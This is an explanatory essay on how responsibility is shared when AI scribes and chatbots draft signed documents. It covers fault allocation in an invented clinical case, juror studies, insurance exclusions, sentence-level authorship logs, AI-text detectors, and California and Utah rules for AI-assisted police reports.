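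Suppose, using made-up figures, that the scribe writes 10 million notes a year and records a withdrawn treatment as given in one note out of 10,000, or 1,000 notes. The maker could spend $200,000 on a check for later corrections in the transcript that catches half of these errors, at $400 for each error avoided. Alternatively, the doctors could spend 15 more seconds on the treatments in every note. At $150 an hour, that is about 63 cents a note, or $6.25 million a year. If they caught five errors in six, each error avoided would cost $7,500.

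The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, because their 15 seconds would also catch wrong doses and invented prescriptions. Even so, the maker looks like the cheapest avoider of this particular error by a wide margin, although the jury gave it the smallest share of the fault. The answer changes if the doctor changed his mind without saying so, because no software could have caught that and he could have fixed the note in a few seconds.

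If this maker bore the whole loss, the patient would collect $20,000 and go without the other $380,000. The maker would also have little reason to spend $200,000 avoiding accidents, since it can lose only $20,000. Calabresi suggested that when the cheapest avoider is hard to identify, the cost should go to the party best placed to bargain with the others. Here that is the hospital, which can refuse to buy a scribe that has no check for corrections, insist that the maker carry insurance, and tell its doctors what to look for.

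The principle is more useful to lawmakers and people writing contracts than to a jury deciding one injured patient's case. The jury would need figures like those above, and the maker would have most of them.

### Why discipline does not follow the percentages

A medical board would ask whether the doctor read the note before he signed it, whether he had done this before, and what he did when he learned of the error. It would not halve his suspension because a jury put half of the fault elsewhere. It could discipline him even if the second doctor had noticed the mistake and the patient had lost nothing. It could also decide that one missed line did not call for discipline, and he would still owe his share of the $400,000.

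In *Couvrette*, Judge Clarke split the opponents' legal fees between the lawyers by percentage but based the fines on the number of false citations.

Sharing the fault reduces what a professional pays, but not what the professional had to do beforehand. The doctor owed the patient a full and proper check, and the hospital owed her proper supervision of its software. The jury's 50 percent reflects only how far each of them fell short relative to the other. If each extra party reduced the duty, a doctor could owe patients less by using more software, and a lawyer could owe the court less by adding colleagues to the brief. The lawyers in *Johnson* worked roughly on that basis, each assuming that someone else was checking.

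The law already allows for how little control a signer had, because the duty is to take reasonable care. A doctor who could not have caught an error may not have breached that duty. This addresses the complaint behind the moral crumple zone, that holding such a signer responsible is harsh.

Castro (2026), a physician, concludes in the opinion piece *AI in clinical documentation* that when AI writes a note, a human "must still own the consequences". That is right about the chart. The doctor in the invented case has to correct the note, tell the patient and warn the second doctor himself, and these duties can't be divided by percentage. But he doesn't necessarily have to pay for the whole loss, and if the hospital employs him, he may pay nothing.

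### How jurors assign blame when AI was involved

Real juries have said very little about AI so far, and most malpractice cases settle, so the evidence comes from experiments in which lay people judge hypothetical cases.

In an early experiment, reported in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, Hohenstein and Jung (2019) had 113 students message a stranger and try to agree on who should get a place in a lifeboat. The stranger was working for the researchers and refused to agree in half of the conversations. Some students used an ordinary messaging app and the others used one that suggested AI-written replies. When the conversation failed, students with the ordinary app put 83.5 percent of the responsibility on the stranger, and students with the AI app put 64 percent, although the stranger never used a suggested reply.

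Hohenstein and Jung concluded that the AI received blame that would otherwise have gone to a person, the reverse of Elish's argument. Part of the drop may come from the form, since only the students with the AI app could choose "AI" as a third answer, which a court would not offer. The software was also very simple by current standards.

In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 US adults to divide the blame in two of four invented accidents, among them a leaked manuscript and an AI system that deleted business files. At first the participants could blame the victim, the person using the AI, the company behind it, or the AI itself. About 36 percent blamed the AI in at least one case. The researchers then explained that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the blame again.

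Three participants initially divided the blame for the manuscript the same way: 10 percent to the author, 40 to the company, 35 to the editor who used the AI, and 15 to the AI. One of them then moved the AI's 15 percent to the company. Another spread it roughly in proportion to the other shares, which gave the author 12, the company 47 and the editor 41. The third gave the author 25, the company 30 and the editor 45, which reduced the company's share and more than doubled the author's.

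The victim or the user received extra blame in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. Much of that was proportional spreading, which many people would consider fair, but in 26 answers the victim or the user gained more than a proportional share. If jurors in the $400,000 case thought "the AI" was 20 percent at fault and the maker was not a defendant, proportional spreading alone would raise the doctor's share from $200,000 to $250,000 and the hospital's from $120,000 to $150,000. A signer therefore has good reason to make sure the maker is also sued.

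Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether jurors adjust their percentages once they know the consequences. They taught some participants a rule with a cutoff, such as one that gives a victim nothing at 50 percent fault, and showed them the resulting payments on a live calculator. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the cutoff, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not learned such a rule. One person lowered the victim's fault from 50 percent to 49, calling it "a small adjustment".

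They use these results to argue for joint and several liability among everyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive already allows this among companies liable for the same damage. In 2026, Colorado instead made developers and deployers liable according to their relative fault in discrimination suits over automated decisions. In the invented case, the proposal would make the hospital and the doctor bear the $60,000 loss instead of the patient. That is easy to defend for the hospital, which chose a supplier with no money, but harder for the doctor, who had no say in the purchase.

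Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 lay people to judge radiologists accused of missing an abnormality. In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned, half did when an AI system had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

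The middle result is the closest to a signed note, because the doctor and the software made the same mistake. The AI's agreement helped the radiologist only a little. It helped him more when the researchers also told participants how often the AI wrongly clears a scan, and the share siding with the patient fell to a third. A doctor who signed a scribe's note might not get the same benefit, because jurors who learn that scribes often make mistakes may feel sorry for him or may decide that he should have read more carefully.

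The third result matters to doctors who edit drafts. Suppose the scribe had correctly written that the doctor gave no injection, and the doctor had changed the note to say he gave one. If the hospital kept the draft, the patient's lawyer could show jurors that the software's version was correct.

The same team later tested whether the order of work matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed the AI had flagged. Nearly 75 percent found that he had failed in his duty if he looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53 percent if he had also read it beforehand. AJMC (2026) cautions that the study cannot predict real verdicts and that nobody knows whether a second reading would help when the AI misses the problem too. A doctor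 who jots down the main points of a visit before opening a scribe's draft would likewise have evidence that he had formed his own view.

A larger study found a milder version of the same pattern. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians about a cancer patient whose chemotherapy dose harmed her. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a seven-point scale. When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans rated accepting it 5.45 and rejecting it 4.74. When it recommended an unusual dose, accepting and rejecting scored about the same. German physicians, who advise courts as experts, also preferred the doctor who accepted standard advice. The answers date from 2023 and 2024, and opinions about AI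 may have changed since.

None of these experiments involved a false sentence in a signed document, and the participants decided without hearing lawyers or deliberating with other jurors. Still, the results suggest that a doctor who says "the software got it wrong too" will get limited sympathy.

### What insurers will pay for

In practice, insurers pay most large awards. Until recently they paid for losses involving AI under ordinary policies, because those policies did not exclude them. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) calls this "silent AI" and reports that it is ending. Insurers worry that one fault in a widely used system could produce thousands of identical claims at once, and they have little history on which to base premiums. A scribe that mishandles spoken corrections in every hospital that uses it has this kind of fault.

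In January 2026, the company that drafts standard insurance forms in the United States introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of the three listed in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) removes cover for bodily injury arising out of generative AI from the part of a general policy that insures a company's products. A scribe maker with that exclusion might have no insurance for the patient's injury, and so could have only $20,000 to offer.

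These forms apply to general business policies, not malpractice insurance, so they would probably not affect the doctor's own cover. But Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are also spreading through errors and omissions policies, the professional cover that consultants and many other advisers buy.

Lyons expects disputes over how far the exclusions reach, and a signed note would be a difficult example. The injury in the invented case arose out of both the scribe's mistake and the doctor's failure to read one line. If his policy excluded injuries arising out of generative AI, he would want to blame the software in court but tell his insurer that his own carelessness was the cause. Before signing anything the scribe produces, he should ask the insurer in writing whether it covers errors in AI-drafted notes.

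## How a sentence-level record of authorship works

The doctor in the invented clot case would want to show a court that the AI scribe wrote the sentence about the injection. The signed note can't show this, because the scribe's words and his look the same on the page. He would need the scribe's draft, the transcript and a list of his own edits, all matched to that sentence. Software can collect this material while people work on a document, and researchers have tried several ways to do this.

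### Three different records

People use the word "provenance" for three kinds of record. An authorship record shows who or what produced the words. A source link connects a sentence to the evidence for it, such as a passage of a transcript or a page of a judgment. An approval record shows who reviewed and accepted the text, and when.

For the sentence about the injection, the authorship record would name the scribe, the source link would lead to the doctor's words about giving an injection, and the approval record would show that he signed the note. All three would be accurate, although the patient never got the injection. Such records help an investigator find out how a false sentence got into a document, but they don't show that any sentence is true.

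Readers can easily mistake one kind of record for another. A doctor's signature on a note shows only that he approved it, but a reader may think he wrote it. A reader may also take a link to a real court case as proof that the case supports the point, when the case may have decided something else.

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, has a general model called PROV that can hold all three. Xexéo (2026) explains in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* that PROV describes a history through entities, activities and agents. In a clinic, the recording, transcript, draft and signed note would be entities. Transcribing, drafting, editing and signing would be activities, and the scribe software and the doctor would be agents. An investigator could start at the signed note and follow the chain back to the recording.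 But PROV has no categories for distinguishing a spelling correction from a newly generated paragraph, so anyone who uses it for writing has to add them.

*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 198 interactive AI systems described in research papers and found that they rarely track what came from the user and what came from the system.

### What people remember a week later

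Without a record of who wrote each sentence, the usual method is to ask the signer, as the courts did in *Fletcher* and *Farris*. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 184 adults in the United States and Britain remembered which ideas and sentences were their own and which came from a chatbot. Each participant came up with 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each idea. They did half of each task alone and half with a chatbot, so the chatbot helped with the idea, the sentence, both or neither.

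About a week later, the participants saw their sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered, they decided whether the idea was their own or came with AI support, then did the same for the wording. The table gives the share of correct answers, as estimated by the study's statistical model.

| Where the idea came from | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the wording |
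|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When the AI supplied the idea and the participant wrote the sentence, people did worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing, because they usually remembered the idea as their own. Participants were about equally sure of their right and wrong answers. They also overestimated how well they had done, by 12 percent for ideas and 6 percent for wording.

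A lawyer probably remembers an important brief better than these volunteers remembered 40 ideas about other people's problems, but has to remember it for longer. The lawyer in *Farris* had to explain in February a brief he had filed in October. Judges punish evasive answers more heavily than honest ones, and a signer who sincerely misremembers could look evasive. A log made during drafting would protect that signer.

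### Logging the writing as it happens

*The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2023) describes HaLLMark, a research tool that puts a text editor next to a chat window for GPT-4. The tool saves each request and the AI's response on a card, and labels the request as one for new text or for editing. When the writer copies a passage from a card into the document, the tool highlights the passage as AI-written and links it to the card. If the writer then changes some of the words, the tool removes the highlight from that part and counts it as the writer's own. A chart shows how much of the document the writer and the AI have each written.

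Thirteen published creative writers each spent 20 minutes on a short story with HaLLMark and 20 minutes on another with an ordinary editor and chat window. AI-written text made up 13.7 percent of the average story with the ordinary tools and 3.5 percent with HaLLMark, although the writers sent the AI about as many requests with each.

The drop shows that writers respond to being monitored, even by themselves, but it is harder to tell what they did differently. One said that the highlighting encouraged them to modify the AI's text. Since rewording a passage removes it from the AI's share, that share could fall even if just as much of the story began with the AI. A doctor who saw the same highlighting might check the AI scribe's sentences more carefully, or might only reword them until the highlighting disappeared.

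Other tools record different things. DraftMarks, a research system from 2026, saves versions of a document and shows readers where the writer revised it, using marks that resemble eraser crumbs. Grammarly Authorship, a commercial product, separates typed, pasted and AI-assisted text and can replay the writing session. *Humanly* (2026) describes a platform that records typing and any AI help inside its own workspace, then produces a sealed certificate of the session that others can inspect.

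The most detailed of these logs comes from a system called Reactant, which Xiao (2026), in *Who Asked for This?*, built to store every AI edit as a separate transaction. It works in this order:

1. The author types an instruction into the document, next to the passage it concerns, such as a request to shorten the paragraph.
2. An AI agent carries out the instruction on a copy of the file.
3. The agent submits a list of its changes, giving the exact position of every piece of text it added, deleted or transformed.
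4. Ordinary software checks that these changes turn the old text into exactly the new text.
5. The system saves the instruction word for word, the text before and after, the list of changes, and the name of the AI model if it is available.

Xiao's example is the sentence "We recieved report from the the editor yesterday." A single request to proofread it produces three changes: the agent corrects the spelling of "received", adds a missing "the" and deletes a repeated one. Comparing the two versions afterwards would show the final words, but not whether the agent corrected "recieved" or deleted it and wrote a new word. Reactant keeps the link between the old word and the new one, so an author can click on a word and trace it back through earlier versions to the request that led to it.

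Three of Xiao's colleagues used the system for more than four months, each for at least 100 transactions. One of them was puzzled by a passage in a paper written with a student and used the log to trace it to a vague instruction from the student, which had also caused the agent to change a second file. A court investigating a brief would want this kind of information. However, the evidence is only three informal accounts from experienced researchers, and Xiao did not formally compare the system with other tools. The software also checks only that the agent's list matches the text, not that the agent understood the request or got the facts right.

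### Labels and layered signatures

A complete log is too long for most readers, so Xexéo proposes a short label that an author can attach to a document, a section or a paragraph. The label has up to six scores: how much an existing text was reworked, how the text was first produced, how thoroughly it was reviewed, why the author used AI, who controlled the process, and whether another person could reconstruct it. Production and review have separate scores, so a paragraph that AI generated and an expert checked in full gets a high score on both.

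Authors choose these scores themselves, and nobody has tested whether two people would label the same text alike. Xexéo's own paper suggests that they might not, because it rates its traceability as level 2 in one place and level 3 in another. The scale for reworking a text runs from spelling and grammar through style to reorganising the whole argument. It has no level for correcting a fact, although a doctor who corrects a wrong dose makes a more important change than one who improves the style.

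*ClawXiv* (Kornai, 2026) describes a layered record for research papers that people write with AI. The AI's draft is layer 0, which nobody may change. A person's first edits go into layer 1 as a list of differences from the draft, and each later round of edits gets its own layer. Each editor adds a digital signature that covers the new edits, the time, and a hash of the layer below. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different code. Altering the draft later would therefore invalidate the signatures above it.

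The person who releases the paper signs all the layers together. Kornai argues that this last signature should mean approval, not authorship, because someone who made a few small corrections to an AI's draft could not truthfully sign as its author. The layers record who wrote the text, and the last signature records who approved it. Source links would be needed to show the evidence for the paper's claims.

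When Kornai described the scheme in May 2026, the commands for creating and signing layers were still planned. By default, the system keeps its records for whole papers, on the view that joint research does not need "courtroom-grade micro-attribution of every sentence". Determining who is responsible for a false sentence in a legal brief or a clinical note may require that level of detail.

### Source links in AI scribes

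Some AI scribes let a doctor click on a sentence in the draft to see the part of the transcript it came from, or hear the audio. The language model can cite the relevant passage as it writes each sentence, or a separate program can search the transcript afterwards for the closest match. The closest match may only mention the same subject, so searching afterwards can attach a convincing link to a sentence the scribe invented.

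With a good link, the doctor can check a sentence in a few seconds without relying on memory. If the draft describes an examination that never took place, the link should be missing or lead to a passage about something else. A statement the doctor later withdrew is harder to catch. In the clot case, the link would lead to the doctor's real words about giving an injection, and he would see his mistake only if he read on to where he changed his mind. A tool maker could help by showing later passages on the same subject next to the linked one.

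Links to the transcript also stop working when the hospital deletes it. To keep a link useful, the software would have to copy the supporting words into the record, which would preserve a little of the conversation the hospital meant to delete.

### Five sentences and their record

The table shows an invented paragraph from a clinical note about a sore knee. The software logged the scribe's draft and the doctor's edits, and copied the supporting words from the transcript.

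| Sentence in the signed note | Authorship | Source link | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Three weeks of right knee pain, worse on stairs." | AI scribe, no edits | Patient, 0:42: "About three weeks. Stairs are the worst." | Doctor signed the whole note at 5:43 pm |
| "She takes 400 mg of ibuprofen about four days a week." | AI scribe wrote "She takes ibuprofen regularly for the pain." Doctor reworded it at 5:40 pm | Patient, 2:10: "Two of the 200s, maybe four days a week." | Same signature |
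| "No history of stomach ulcers." | Doctor pasted it from a note of March 2025 | The March 2025 note, whose recording no longer exists | Same signature |
| "Mild swelling, no warmth, full movement." | Doctor typed it | None, because the doctor did not speak during the examination | Same signature |
| "Continue ibuprofen, start physiotherapy, return in four weeks." | AI scribe, no edits | Doctor, 7:31: "Carry on with the ibuprofen, and we'll get you some physio." | Doctor confirmed the plan separately, then signed |

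The sentence about the patient's ibuprofen has the longest history. The log records the scribe's version with the time and software version, then the doctor's version with his login and the time of the change. He kept "She takes" and "ibuprofen", deleted "regularly for the pain", and added the dose and frequency. The source link also had to change. The scribe's version linked to an earlier moment, when the patient mentioned taking ibuprofen for her knee. If the software had kept that link after the edit, it would have tied the dose to a passage that doesn't mention one.

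The other tools would record this edit differently. HaLLMark would still attribute only three of the sentence's eleven words to the AI. Reactant would keep both versions but mark the doctor's typing as a change with no corresponding AI request. Kornai's scheme would put the scribe's version in layer 0 and the doctor's changes in a signed layer 1. Xexéo's label goes no finer than the paragraph, so all five sentences would share one set of scores.

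Suppose the patient has a bleeding ulcer three weeks later and turns out to have had one in 2019. Someone who saw only the signed note might suspect the scribe of inventing the sentence about her history. The authorship record shows that the scribe had no part in it, and the source link leads to the March 2025 note, from which the investigator has to keep tracing the error. The examination findings have no source link because the doctor typed what he felt when he examined her, so the missing link is no reason to think he made them up. Software that treated every unlinked sentence as suspicious would flag some of the best evidence in the note.

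### How the records fail

The simplest failure occurs when text comes from outside the system. HaLLMark highlights what a writer copies from its own cards, so a paragraph from another chatbot would have no mark unless the writer added one. Reactant labels such a paragraph as a change made outside the system, which is accurate but doesn't show whether the writer typed or pasted it. Grammarly's tool can show that someone pasted text, but a writer can avoid that by retyping a chatbot's answer. *Humanly* tests for automated typing, which doesn't identify a person retyping an answer.

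Even a complete log leaves it unclear who wrote a lightly paraphrased passage. Kornai points out that a list of differences marks the passage as changed but doesn't flag that its authorship is in question. He suggests adding a note that someone lightly reworded the paragraph, but this depends on the editor's honesty. A safer rule would be to always keep the AI's version next to the final one, so that readers can judge how much the doctor or lawyer changed.

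When a person puts an AI's idea in their own words, the text doesn't show that the idea came from the AI. Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot what a case decided, gets a wrong answer and writes the paragraph himself. A log of the brief would show only his typing. HaLLMark lets writers mark such text as influenced by the AI, and the writers in the study marked about 3 percent of their stories this way. But they have to remember to do it, and Zindulka and colleagues found that memory was worst when the idea was the AI's and the words were the person's own. A record of what the lawyer asked the chatbot would be better evidence than a record of what he typed in the brief.

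Logs can also be missing. The writer may have worked in a program that keeps none, or the hospital may have deleted the draft, unless a law or its own policy required keeping it. Even careful users leave gaps. When Xiao used Reactant to write the introduction to the paper about it, 23 of the 62 recorded versions came from changes made outside the system. Ordinary typing could explain all of them, so a gap is not evidence that AI wrote the text.

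Writers also have a reason to leave gaps in the log. *Human-AI Interaction Traces as Blackout Poetry* (2026) cites research in which readers often reacted badly when they learned that a writer had used AI, and those who already disliked AI lost the most trust. A professional who expects clients or patients to see the log may use AI where the log won't record it.

Finally, someone may tamper with the record. HaLLMark lets writers edit their own history because its designers wanted to help writers disclose their use of AI, not to police them. Signatures and hashes make later changes visible, but *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) notes that a valid signature does not establish that the recorded history is true or complete. Anyone with the signing key could invent a draft, sign it and build a consistent set of layers on top. A hospital could make this harder by sending each day's hashes to an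 outside body. The hashes would reveal nothing about the patients, but they would show whether that day's record was later changed.

### Detecting AI sentences afterwards

If nobody kept a log, someone may run the finished text through software that tries to detect AI writing. SeqXGPT, from 2023, classifies each sentence in a document that a person and an AI wrote together. *HACo-Det* (2025) tested detectors on words and sentences in such documents. Statistical methods did about as well as random guessing on words, and most did worse than guessing on sentences. DeBERTa, a model trained for the task, reached an F1 score of 0.83 out of 1 on words.

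*Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) uses four degrees of AI involvement instead of labeling a text as either human or AI. That fits mixed documents better, but assigning one degree to a whole text doesn't show which sentences the AI wrote.

Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, asked who contributed the idea in a sentence, regardless of who wrote the words. They started with 12,660 human reviews of scientific papers and had AI models polish some, expand the main criticisms from others, and write further reviews from scratch. GPT-4o, one of those models, then labelled the point of each sentence in the polished and expanded reviews as human, AI or mixed. On reviews that GPT-4o had worked on, the detector SeqXGPT scored 73 out of 100 at telling these apart. When the researchers rewrote the AI-written sentences in a plain,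 neutral style, its score fell to 49. Their own system, which they designed to ignore style, fell from 94 to 67.

Even the neutral sentences kept some clues to their source. Human reviewers drew on knowledge from outside the paper in 28 percent of their points, compared with 2.7 percent for the AI. That clue would be much weaker in a clinical note, because the doctor and the scribe both draw on the same conversation.

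Schnell explains that better software can't remove every error, because some sentences could have come from either a person or an AI, and no detector can separate those by their wording. If human and AI texts are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½ × (1 − TV), where TV, the total variation, measures how much the two kinds of writing differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no text could have come from both. With a TV of 0.8, even the best possible detector would be wrong about one text in ten. Single sentences are hard to classify because shorter texts usually provide less evidence, and a stock phrase such as "no known drug allergies" provides almost none.

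The reliability of a detector's result also depends on how common AI text is. In Schnell's example, a detector is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of essay, but only 1 percent of the essays come from an AI. Only 16 percent of the essays it flags are therefore AI-written. In clinical notes, the "human" label is the less reliable one. Suppose an AI scribe drafts 900 of every 1,000 sentences and doctors type the other 100. The same detector would label 140 sentences as human, but the scribe would have written 45 of them, about a third.

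Detectors can also be unfair to particular writers. Schnell describes a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 percent of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.6 percent, so real AI help made them look more human. Those detectors are old, and later ones built for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a standardised test, showed no such bias. But a lawyer accused because of a detector's score could fairly ask whether anyone had tested that detector on briefs.

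A log is stronger evidence than an AI detector's score because it records the writing as it happens, while a detector estimates the process from the finished text. A detector also can't supply a source link or show who approved the text. Its one real advantage is that it works without the writer's cooperation. If a judge doubts a signer's account, a high score could reasonably justify demanding the drafts and the chatbot history, but not imposing a sanction.

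## Whether a sentence-level record changes who is responsible

Suppose the hospital in the clot case had kept the scribe's draft, the transcript and a log of every edit, showing who wrote the sentence about the injection. These records would hardly change who has to correct the note. They could change whether a medical board disciplines the doctor, and how the doctor, the hospital and the tool maker split the $400,000. The same records could help the doctor on one of these questions and hurt them on the other.

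### The signature covers every sentence

A doctor who signs a note that falsely says a patient has had her injection misinforms the next doctor. On this view, the signature makes the doctor responsible for the false line, whether the doctor typed it or left it in a draft. Courts have treated lawyers the same way. In *Farris*, the lawyer admitted that the AI had produced the false quotations, so the judges already knew most of what a log would have shown them, and they still punished him.

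A sentence-level record could weaken the signature if it encouraged signers to think of some sentences as the software's, because nobody would then vouch for those sentences.

The doctor must answer for the chart and correct it, whoever wrote the line. But a log can also reveal faults that other people should correct. If the draft shows that the AI scribe ignored a spoken correction, the hospital should search its other notes for the same fault, and the maker should fix the software. Without the draft, both might blame the error on a tired doctor.

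The argument is weaker for discipline, because a board or judge looks at what the signer did. A log showing an hour of careful edits would help an honest lawyer who missed one quotation. A log of her AI use would have hurt the signer in *Fletcher*, who told the court she had used AI only to organise and tidy her arguments.

The argument that a sentence-level record doesn't change who is responsible is weakest on compensation. A jury that divides fault has to know what each party did, and the record is often the only good evidence of that.

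### What a log can and cannot prove

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis written for California legislators, recounts testimony that an AI tool recorded an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned the pine needles in their yard. If the hospital had kept the draft and the transcript, the doctor could quickly show that the software had introduced the error.

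Without a sentence-level record, a claim against the tool maker tends to fail for lack of proof, and the loss stays with the signer and the hospital. Some of the unfairness Elish describes in moral crumple zones therefore comes from missing evidence, which a log can supply.

The position paper *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) argues that a provenance record can establish that AI took part in the work but not whether any person understands the resulting judgment, endorses it and will defend it. Better software will not remove this limit. Ye's main example is peer review of scientific papers. The log could look identical for a reviewer who weighed a model-written criticism and agreed with it before submitting it, and for one who submitted the same criticism without being able to explain it.

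*Nobody Did This* (Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues, 2026), the proposal for the workshop that accepted Ye's paper, describes a planned exercise to make the same point. Participants would receive a finished report, its drafts and a complete log of the AI's involvement, and would have to work out who had the central idea and who should be accountable if the main claim was wrong. The organisers expected that the log would not settle either question.

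Neither paper offers measurements, and their examples are mostly about judgments and ideas. A log is more useful for plain facts. Whether the patient had an injection does not depend on anyone's endorsement, and knowing that the doctor said one thing and the software wrote another helps a great deal. Ye's objection is much stronger for a sentence such as "the patient is unlikely to have a clot". The log can show that the software proposed the sentence and the doctor kept it, but only questioning the doctor will show whether he had reasons for it.

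Ye suggests that institutions identify the judgments a person must be able to explain and defend, instead of recording every prompt. For a clinical note, those might be the diagnosis and the plan. This would take less work than keeping a full log, but it would not help anyone trace a wrong dose.

### California and Utah write rules for police reports

AI-assisted police reports are the best test of these arguments because two American states have already passed laws on them. The law professor Ferguson (2025) explains in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a police report is often the only official account of an incident, and that it shapes decisions about detention and plea bargains.

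For a police report, the signer is the officer, the deploying organisation is the police agency, and the tool maker is usually Axon, the largest supplier of body-worn cameras to US police. Utah's SB 180 took effect in May 2025 and California's SB 524 in January 2026. The table shows the text of Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) beside California Legislature's *Penal Code section 13663*, which is SB 524 as enacted.

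| Subject | Utah, SB 180 | California, SB 524 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A disclaimer in the report that it contains AI-generated content | The name of every AI program used and a fixed sentence about AI use, either on each page or in the body of the text |
| What the signer promises | To have read and reviewed the report for accuracy | To have reviewed the report, and that its facts are true and correct |
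| First draft | No requirement | The agency keeps it for as long as it keeps the report |
| Audit trail | No requirement | The agency records who used the AI and which video and audio went into the report |
| Status of drafts | No provision | Only the signed report counts as the officer's statement |

California's fixed disclosure is "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." A reader learns that AI was used but not where, so the disclosure gives a defence lawyer little more than a reason to ask for the first draft.

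The signature affects responsibility more than the record does. An officer in California vouches that the facts are true, whereas a lawyer under Rule 11 vouches only for a reasonable inquiry. SB 524 therefore makes the officer responsible for every sentence. It also requires the agency to keep evidence of how the sentences were produced, but that record does not excuse the officer.

The rule on drafts protects officers from having to defend words they never adopted. If the AI's draft has a suspect confessing and the officer deletes that line, a lawyer can't quote the draft as something the officer said. But the section does not keep the draft out of evidence. Suppose a man says "yeah" while listening to an officer, the AI's draft records him as saying "yeah", and the signed report says he admitted the theft. His lawyer can show the officer both versions and ask what changed.

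The law sets no penalty for an agency that loses a draft. The audit trail has to identify the person who used the AI, but not a sergeant who later rewrote a paragraph. The law's definition of AI refers to systems that work from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so it might not cover an officer who types notes into an ordinary chatbot.

The gap in the record between the first draft and the final report was a deliberate compromise. The California Legislature (2025) first considered a bill that would have made agencies keep every draft. KQED's *New State Law Requires Additional Safeguards When Police Use Generative AI* quotes the president of a police union group, who said this would have "created broad liability" and burdened short-staffed departments, and who welcomed the narrower version. His objection is some evidence that records affect who pays, because keeping extra drafts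 would not create liability if a signature alone settled who was responsible.

### The dispute over Draft One

Axon's Draft One transcribes body camera audio and drafts a report from the transcript. It leaves bracketed gaps for details that nobody said aloud. The officer fills the gaps, edits the text, signs an acknowledgement, and submits the report or copies it into the agency's system.

After investigating public records and Axon's manuals, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that Draft One kept neither the AI's first draft nor any later version, so nobody could tell afterwards which parts the officer had written. Axon did not deny this. One of its product managers had told a round table that the company did not store the original draft "by design" because it did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors.

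Another Axon representative compared Draft One to a word processor, since officers have never had to save each version of a report as they type. EFF replied that Draft One, unlike a word processor, adds a second author. EFF's argument is stronger, because a word processor doesn't add facts to a report, so no one will need to find out whether it invented a detail such as a gun.

Axon's customers pointed to the audit logs, and the Fresno police told KQED in October 2025 that Draft One already produced the audit trail the new law required. The police were right about that requirement. The logs showed that an officer had asked for a draft and signed the acknowledgement, which identified who approved the report. But EFF was right about authorship, because the logs didn't show who wrote any given sentence.

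Reports drafted with AI could be hard even to find. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list theirs. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, requires a printed disclosure, so it could search for the words "draft one", and it found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. The disclosure was more useful to auditors there than the software's own logs.

When California's governor signed SB 524 in October 2025, EFF pointed out that police could not comply using Draft One as it then worked unless officers saved the drafts themselves. Axon then changed the product to keep the original AI draft. Its *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the feature as planned for December 2025 and gives the new legislation as the reason.

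The feature is off until an administrator turns it on. It saves the AI's draft but none of the officer's later versions. One optional setting deletes a draft when the agency deletes the recordings it was based on, so a California agency that keeps reports longer than recordings would break the law by using that setting. Axon's guide advises such agencies to leave it off.

A more serious problem is that Draft One doesn't save the extra details it invites officers to speak or type before it writes the draft. It works those details into the narrative, but the log shows only that the officer supplied some.

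Suppose an officer types that a man reached for his waistband, and Draft One turns this into a polished sentence. The saved draft will contain the sentence, but nothing in the transcript will support it. An investigator who compares them would conclude that the AI invented the movement and blame Axon for the officer's claim. California's law defines a first draft as one that AI alone produced, but here the claim came from the officer. Saving the officer's notes with the draft would easily fix this.

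Before the change, EFF had warned that an officer caught in a contradiction while testifying could say the AI wrote the awkward part, and nobody could disprove it. The saved draft makes that excuse much riskier for ordinary edits, but the excuse still works for anything the officer typed beforehand.

### What has changed in 2026

California's law has so far had its clearest effect on the tool maker, which built a record it had earlier chosen not to build. The effect on police agencies is less clear. On 31 December 2025, the day before the law (SB 524) took effect, the San Diego Police Department told officers about it and said the department did not authorise generative AI for writing reports (*Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2025). In June 2026, the department extended the ban to search warrants and other official documents, and warned about leaks of personal information (*Artificial Intelligence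 (AI) Use and Prohibitions*, 2026).

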